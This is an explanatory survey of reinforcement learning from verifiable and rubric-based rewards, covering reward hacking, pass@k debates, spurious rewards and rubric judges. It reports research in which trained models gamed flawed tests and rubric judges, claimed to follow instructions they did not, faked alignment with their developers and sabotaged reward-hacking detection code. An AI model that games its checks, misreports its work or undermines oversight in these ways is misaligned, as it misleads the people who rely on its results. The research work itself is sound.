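A policy trained against tests can learn to pass them without solving the problem, for example by producing the expected outputs only for the tested inputs. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed verifier and found that a policy trained with ordinary RLVR converged on exploiting the flaw.

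They then added a second model, a discriminator, which learns to distinguish human solutions from the policy's. The reward is the verifier's result, 1 or 0, multiplied by the discriminator's estimated probability that a person wrote the solution. An exploit that looks nothing like human work therefore gets little reward even when it passes the verifier. With this reward, real accuracy on the puzzle rose from 20% to 60%, with very little reward hacking. The method requires human solutions, and an exploit that resembled them would still get a high reward.

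The same method helped with a less obvious problem in bug fixing. A policy that Damani and colleagues trained with ordinary RLVR often rewrote the whole program, despite instructions not to. The rewritten programs passed their tests, so this wasn't cheating, but a programmer would have to read all the new code to trust it. Adding the discriminator kept the changes about as small as human ones while accuracy rose from 50% to 65%.

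More worrying, a policy that learns to cheat on tests may also misbehave elsewhere. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They used extra training documents or instructions to tell a pretrained model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to do things that training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and, when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

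Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. Three measures helped. The researchers could prevent the cheating, use more varied prompts in safety training, or use inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This is probably because cheating with permission has less in common with deceit, so training on it doesn't strengthen deceitful behaviour in general. The researchers had taught the model how to cheat and chosen tasks where it could, so the study shows that learning to cheat can lead to other misbehaviour but gives little idea of how often it does.

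### Whether RLVR teaches new abilities

R1-Zero's rise on AIME could mean that training taught it to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

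In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 1%. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and questions about images, with several families of models. Trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but base models caught up and then solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one of the team's training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256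 attempts fell.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can get answers right by luck. Guessing whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would get an AIME problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. To check for this, the researchers read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. On AIME, it had valid solutions to 5 of 6. The same trend appeared in code, where guessing is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

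The team also reports that the base model was already fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions. That analysis used only two AIME problems, so the pass@k results are much stronger evidence. A model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts. This kind of training, called distillation, evidently can teach a model something new.

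Greater reliability is still valuable. Someone with an AIME problem and no answer key can't tell which of 256 attempts is right, so a model that gets it right 90% of the time is far more useful than one that gets it right 1% of the time. The line between a new ability and a rare one also depends on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concede that enough random tokens would contain a correct solution, but argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are a realistic limit.

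### Longer runs and harder problems

Training might also create new abilities by combining old ones. Suppose a solution needs ten unusual steps, and the base model takes each with a probability of 10%. It would produce the whole solution about once in 10 billion attempts. If training on easier problems raised each probability to 80%, the model would succeed in about 11% of attempts. Most people would call that a new ability, even though the base model could already take each step.

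*ProRL* (2025) reports results that fit this account. Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, with a KL penalty and regular resets of the reference model. The trained model solved some problems that its base model never solved, however many attempts it had. Yue and colleagues mostly tested models with shorter training on mathematics or code alone, and left open whether more training would change their result. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest.

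GRPO learns nothing from problems that the policy never solves. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first found such problems by giving the model 256 attempts at each. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve, and afterward ran ordinary GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They did this three times for each of five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

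Compared with the base models, plain RLVR lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points, which supports Yue and colleagues. The new procedure raised it by 9.8 points. Some of that gain must come from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that rewards alone can extend what a model can do. But the teacher provided only a few dozen worked solutions, and reinforcement learning was probably largely responsible for turning them into a general improvement.

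### Gains from random rewards

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the view that RLVR teaches reasoning comes from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, which was newer than the model.

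Random rewards should have no effect on average, because a good response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a bad one. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how far a rare token's probability can rise on each batch. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 would have to pass 1.08 to be clipped, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its rise. Random rewards could then gradually strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code, which helps it with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* instead describes these updates as mainly changing how widely the policy spreads probability across responses.

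Another explanation is contamination. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that the model can't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* counters that its own training problems don't appear in Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but the model could still have memorised the test problems.

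Contamination can't easily explain a result from October 2026. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) continued training a partly trained OLMo 2 model on prompts that had an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem. Coin tosses determined the rewards. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The results were very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, which doesn't fit the earlier finding that random rewards help only Qwen models.

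Neither the prompts nor the rewards in that experiment contained any mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. The instruction seems to have brought out useful habits that some of the random updates then reinforced. A large benchmark gain after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that rewarding correct answers caused it. To check, a developer could repeat the run with random rewards and test both models on problems written after pretraining.

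## Rubrics and mixed rewards

A rubric is a way to score responses that a program can't check as it would check arithmetic, such as medical advice. It replaces the question "Is this a good answer?" with a list of narrower questions, each with a weight. An AI judge answers them, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Ideally each question is almost as easy to check as arithmetic, although the judge still has to read the response and decide.

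### Marking two answers

Suppose someone writes, "I twisted my ankle yesterday and it's swollen. Do I need an X-ray?" This invented rubric has four criteria, one of them negative.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to get an X-ray if you can't take four steps | +5 | yes | yes |
| Says to get an X-ray if pressing on the ankle bones hurts | +3 | yes | no |
| Suggests resting and raising the ankle | +2 | no | yes |
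| Says you can run on it once painkillers stop the pain | −6 | no | yes |
| Total | | 8 | 1 |

*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) divides each total by the 10 points available, which gives A a reward of 0.8 and B a reward of 0.1. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead awards points for avoiding a negative criterion, which would give A 14 points out of 16 and B 7, or rewards of 0.88 and 0.44. The second set of rewards is the first set shifted and rescaled, so GRPO turns both into the same advantages.

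A third answer might give both reasons for an X-ray, suggest resting and raising the ankle, and say nothing about running. It would score a perfect 1.0 even if it also recommended three times the safe dose of paracetamol, because the rubric doesn't mention painkiller doses. The rubric's author could add a criterion about doses, but would have to anticipate the problem, and an answer can be harmful in many other ways.

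### Between a preference and a check

Training with a rubric whose only criterion can be checked by a program, such as "the final answer is 408", is the same as RLVR. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes RLVR as a special case of its method. Most rubrics fall between this case and the opposite extreme, where the only criterion is "the answer is good" and the rubric works as an ordinary pointwise judge.

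Unlike a ranking, rubric marks show why one answer did better than another and whether all the answers to a prompt are poor. GRPO discards most of the information about how good the group is as a whole when it subtracts the group's average, but developers can still use the marks to track progress.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested rubrics on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote a rubric for each question after reading a reference answer, with seven or eight criteria on average. One medical question is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Its rubric includes the recommended dose, so the judge can check an answer without knowing how to calculate it.

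The team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, with 16 responses to each question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tried marking each criterion separately and adding up the weights, but got the best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. The weighted sum is easier to inspect because it shows where each point came from.

The baseline used the same judge and the same ten-point scale without a rubric. Rubrics improved on it by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

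Another experiment used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 for testing. HealthBench includes rubrics written by physicians, so the team could compare them with rubrics written by models.

| Training in Gunjal and colleagues | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
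| Judge with a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with a model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge with the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much as showing the judge the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat the reference-answer method, but the difference in their table is only 0.3 points. Writing the rubric from a reference answer added about four more points and worked as well as using the physicians' rubrics.

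The importance labels and negative criteria seemed to matter less. Removing the labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the negative criteria left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write poor negative criteria because they can't easily predict what a policy will get wrong.

The main weakness of the experiment is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers. A policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would have scored higher on HealthBench too. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the policy really improved.

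### HealthBench's physicians

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, most of which a language model had generated. A typical conversation has 11 criteria.

HealthBench began as an evaluation, but its criteria also work as a reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on 4,000 of the HealthBench conversations and tests on the other 1,000. The split prevents the policy from learning the test rubrics directly. But the same group of physicians wrote the rubrics for both sets in the same style, so a higher score could partly reflect that the policy has learned what these rubrics tend to reward.

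Physicians also checked whether responses met 34 criteria that many conversations share. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed their 60,896 judgements, each either "met" or "not met". The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two of them answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Their actual agreement is just over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. By the same measure, InstructGPT's labellers were 45% of the way there when comparing whole responses. The tasks are different, but yes-or-no questions evidently don't make medical quality easy to check.

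*RubricsTree* (2026) calls these shared criteria "deterministic" and "unambiguous" and uses them as a reward for that reason. Physicians may well have agreed that an answer should advise emergency care when it's needed, but they often disagreed about whether a particular answer did.

Very little of the variation came from some physicians being stricter than others. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Developers could reduce some of the disagreement by writing more complete conversations, although Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context and ambiguous wording explained only a small part of it.

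HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to mark whether an answer meets each rubric criterion. Measured against physicians' marks, GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1, which weights "met" and "not met" equally, of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample of the data and got 0.707. Marking every criterion as met would match 77% of the physicians' marks but score only about 0.44. The HealthBench paper reports that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, but a policy trained on GPT-4.1's marks could still exploit any consistent mistakes in them.

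*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench's criteria because people wrote and weighted them by hand without clearly explaining why one matters more than another, and because they aren't formally linked to medical evidence. The choice of weights can matter a great deal. In the ankle example, reducing the penalty for advising someone to run from 6 points to 1 would raise B's reward from 0.1 to 0.6.

### Who writes the criteria

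Paying physicians to write a rubric for every training prompt is too expensive, so models write most rubrics. The model needs some idea of what a good answer contains, which can come from a reference answer or from comparing several answers. *QUBRIC* (2026) has a model compare a stronger model's answer with one from the policy and turn the differences into criteria. *RankBuffer* (2026) shows a model seven answers ranked by quality and asks for three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5.

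*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) points out that comparing answers can overlook whatever they have in common. If two answers about an injured ankle both fail to mention tenderness over the bone, comparing them gives the model no reason to include it in the rubric. Liu and Wang's model therefore writes the rubric from the request alone, after reasoning about what the user wants and how an answer could fail.

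Experts can improve rubrics that a model drafts. In *ClinAlign* (2026), policies trained on physician-corrected rubrics did better than policies trained on the uncorrected drafts, especially on HealthBench. Rubrics that a model generated from general principles were competitive with the corrected ones, so experts may not need to edit every rubric. Outside medicine, *Writer-R1* (2026) used rubrics to guide revisions of text. With one writing model, a small rubric generator led to a score of 0.864, compared with 0.838 for human-curated criteria.

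These results suggest that expert knowledge matters more than having an expert write each criterion. A model can turn a good reference answer into a decent checklist, but a checklist made from a wrong reference answer will reward the same error.

### High marks for worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, studied what a policy learns from rubrics over a long training run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

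Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The table shows how often all three panel members rejected those marks.

| Training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false. Both judges made similar mistakes. They counted a partly met criterion as fully met, treated something unstated as implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. A judge making the first mistake might give both ankle points to an answer that suggests rest but doesn't mention raising the ankle.

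The panel is too expensive for many developers, so the team also devised a test that doesn't need a judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training.

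A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics' contents probably explain the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding faults or getting facts right. The policy could raise its score by adding relevant-looking material, and its answers did become longer and contain more false claims. HealthBench has a milder imbalance, with 76% of its weight on inclusion. Mahmoud and colleagues haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. Testing that would require training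 with different weights. The judgements made without a rubric also came from models, so the experiment doesn't show what physicians would have preferred.

### Revising rubrics during training

A fixed rubric gets less useful as training continues, because the policy learns to meet some criteria every time and may find loopholes in others. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) updates the rubric between stages of training and changes how the judge awards marks.

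Fan and Yoon describe a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric required the policy to ask where the patient lived. The policy only remarked that guidelines vary by region, but the judge still gave it the marks. To see how common this was, they had GPT-5.5 delete the part of a response that met a criterion. GPT-4o-mini still marked the criterion as met 82% of the time, compared with 93% when GPT-5.5 deleted an irrelevant sentence instead. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 70% and 95%.

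In their method, the judge gives each criterion three scores from 0 to 1, and the lowest one counts:

criterion score = min(satisfied, present, supported)

If the judge rates the criterion as satisfied but can't find the required content, the scores might be 0.9, 0 and 0.8, and the criterion earns nothing. The same judge gives all three scores, so this helps only if the narrower questions make its scoring more careful. As a separate check, a small language model reads the response and answers multiple-choice questions about the facts the response should contain. Fan and Yoon kept only questions that this model couldn't answer without a response, and they added its score to the rubric reward.

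After each stage, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often. Each kind has an adjustment τ, and the update is

new τ = old τ + η × (failure rate for this kind − average failure rate)

The weight is multiplied by e^τ. If the policy fails one kind of criterion 70% of the time and the average failure rate is 40%, a step size η of 0.5 raises τ by 0.15 and the weight by about 16%. Limits prevent a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one.

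The method also rewrites vague criteria, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Rewriting a rubric to fit the policy's answers could gradually turn it into a description of what the policy already does. Fan and Yoon guard against this by keeping the original requirements fixed and accepting a new wording only if it improves agreement with reference judgements on held-out cases. *SkillCoach* (2026) similarly rejects revisions that only make the judge more confident.

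Compared with GRPO using a fixed judge, MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, by 6 to 20 percentage points depending on the model. The gains on HealthBench's hardest questions were only about 2.5 to 3.2 points.

### Judges that collect evidence

Some criteria are hard to check just by reading. A language model may miscount the words in an essay, while a short program counts them exactly. Liu and Wang's judge can write and run Python code before it marks a response, and it used code in 59% of the examples they collected for training.

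Their rubric has hard rules, which a response either meets or fails, and principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100:

reward = hard rules met + sum of principle scores / (101 × number of principles)

Suppose one response meets two hard rules and scores 80 and 60 on two principles. Its reward is 2 + 140/202, or 2.69. Another response that meets three hard rules and scores 0 on both principles gets 3. The fraction is always less than 1, so high scores on the principles can't make up for breaking a hard rule. That suits a strict word limit, but it could badly distort the reward if the rubric's author wrongly classed a minor preference as a hard rule.

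Liu and Wang's 4-billion-parameter system did better on average than 8-billion-parameter rubric judges that compare responses in pairs, both at predicting preferences and at training policies. But judges that predicted preferences better didn't always train better policies. The pairwise judge that predicted preferences best trained a policy that claimed to have followed its instructions but followed them less well than before training.

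*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) further divides the work between the judge and a scoring tool. For criteria that a program can score, the judge only finds the relevant value in the response and passes it to the tool. The judge marks the remaining criteria itself as 0, 0.5 or 1.

Judging software often requires running it, because a game with plausible code can still freeze when someone plays it. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had a model click and type its way through each application before judging it. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with human votes from 65.6% to 69.1%, but GPT-5.6 Luna showed no clear improvement. On specific requirements, such as whether a character can stand on a platform, accuracy rose to 81.6%, from 77.0% for a judge that read only the code. About 78% of those requirements were broken, so the code-reading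 judge was no more accurate than one that always answered "broken".

The benefits for training were clearer. Chi and colleagues trained one reward model on records of these interactions without the code, so it couldn't reward a policy for writing more code. They trained another on the code alone. Policies trained with the two reward models produced websites of similar quality, but the one trained with the interaction-based model wrote 36% less code, and its websites failed to build less often.

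### Several rewards in one run

A general assistant has to solve equations, write programs and give advice, so its developers need several kinds of reward. They can route mathematics prompts to an answer key, coding prompts to tests, and requests for advice to a rubric or reward model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that one group got better results by combining checks on closed problems with rubrics on open-ended questions than by using either alone.

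Routing can let one kind of task dominate training if the rewards have different scales. Suppose a correct answer to an equation earns 10 points, as in Tülu 3, and a rubric gives at most 1. If half the answers to an equation are right, each right answer scores 5 points above the average for its group. A piece of advice that scores 0.8 in a group averaging 0.5 is only 0.3 above. Without adjustment, mathematics would dominate. GRPO largely avoids this because it divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group.

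Sometimes one response needs two rewards, such as one for correctness and one for style. Developers can add the two, or use correctness as a gate by multiplying them so that a wrong answer gets no reward.

| Response | Correct | Style | Sum | Sum with style counted twice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right but clumsy | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Right and well written | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
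| Wrong but well written | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |

If style counts twice in the sum, the well-written wrong answer beats the clumsy right one. This can't happen with the product, which also needs no weight. But if every answer in a group is wrong, all the products are 0 and the policy learns nothing from that group, whereas with a sum it would still learn to write better. The product also depends completely on the verifier, so a correct answer that the verifier rejects gets no credit for style either.

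Damani and colleagues rewarded bug fixes with this kind of gate and also applied it to stories, which have no correct answer. An AI judge first decided whether the policy's story was better than a human one, and a second model then estimated how human the story seemed. The share of stories that beat human ones rose from 2% to 22%, according to a different, stronger judge. The stories were also more varied than those from a policy trained only to win comparisons.

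Developers can also use different rewards at different times, as DeepSeek did when it saved preference-based rewards for the end of R1's training.

### Four recipes compared

The first two recipes in this table trained general assistants, and the other two come from research on narrower tasks.

| Recipe | Signal for each kind of task | How the signals combine |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | answer keys for mathematics, programs for checkable instructions, preference pairs for general requests | DPO on preferences first, then reinforcement learning on checks |
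| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | rule-based checks for mathematics and code, preference-trained reward models for general requests | mostly checks, with preferences added near the end |
| Bug fixing, Damani and colleagues | tests for correctness, human fixes for style | multiplied |
| Medical questions, Fan and Yoon | rubric marks and a quiz on the response | added |

All four use programs or answer keys where they can, though Fan and Yoon need a language model to take the quiz. They differ mainly in what they use for qualities that a program can't check. A newer practice is to train a specialist model for each area and then combine the specialists. This takes routing further, because each specialist can have its own reward throughout training.

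Companies with closed models reveal much less. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says that it combines signals for correctness, safety and user approval, but not how much each one counts. Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution and says that Claude uses it to rank responses for training. Anthropic hasn't said what share of the reward comes from those rankings.

The companies have been more open about their safety methods. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, by the blogger cameronrwolfe, presents Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment as early forms of rubric reward, because both have a model use written safety rules to generate or judge training data. Even when a company publishes its rules, outsiders still can't tell what other rewards compete with them.

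### What people still do

People now judge far fewer individual responses, but they still supply most of the standards. They write constitutions, reference answers, test problems and some of the rubrics. They also decide which mistakes to penalize, and results from Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this choice needs more attention.

Human preferences also help train the judges. Chi and colleagues' reward model learned from about 20,000 votes by people who had tried two websites. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses preferences to train a model that writes rubrics. Liu and Wang used existing preference labels, some from people and some from models, to filter training examples. A stronger model wrote a rubric and marked two responses without knowing which one the labeller had preferred, and they kept only the 73% of examples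 in which the model's marks agreed with the label. The labels affect what the judge learns even though they never appear in its training text.

The remaining job is to audit the policy by reading a sample of its outputs and looking for faults that the reward missed. Someone reading answers about twisted ankles might notice the paracetamol overdose even though no criterion mentions it.

Some people would call all this indirect human feedback. A physician who writes the criterion "asks where the patient lives" is expressing a preference about answers, and the judge merely applies it thousands of times. On this view, familiar worries about RLHF still apply. If most physicians share a mistaken belief, their criteria will reward answers that reflect it, and someone still has to decide whose values the rubric should be based on.

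The other view is that rubrics are a different method, because a rubric's author never sees the responses that earn the reward. The author therefore has to predict mistakes, whereas a labeller ranking two answers can object to one nobody expected. But the author can take time and consult references, so a rubric may catch a false claim that would have persuaded a hurried labeller.

The disagreement affects where a developer should spend money. If rubrics are an indirect form of human feedback, developers should first find better and more representative rubric writers and record where they disagree. If rubrics are a different method, developers should first look for faults that no rubric writer predicted. Mahmoud and colleagues' results give more support to looking for unpredicted faults, at least with current rubrics. Their stronger judge roughly halved the decline in overall quality, but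 the remaining decline came with faults that the rubrics hardly penalised. A cheap precaution is to have people compare a few hundred of the trained policy's answers with the original model's, without showing them the rubric.
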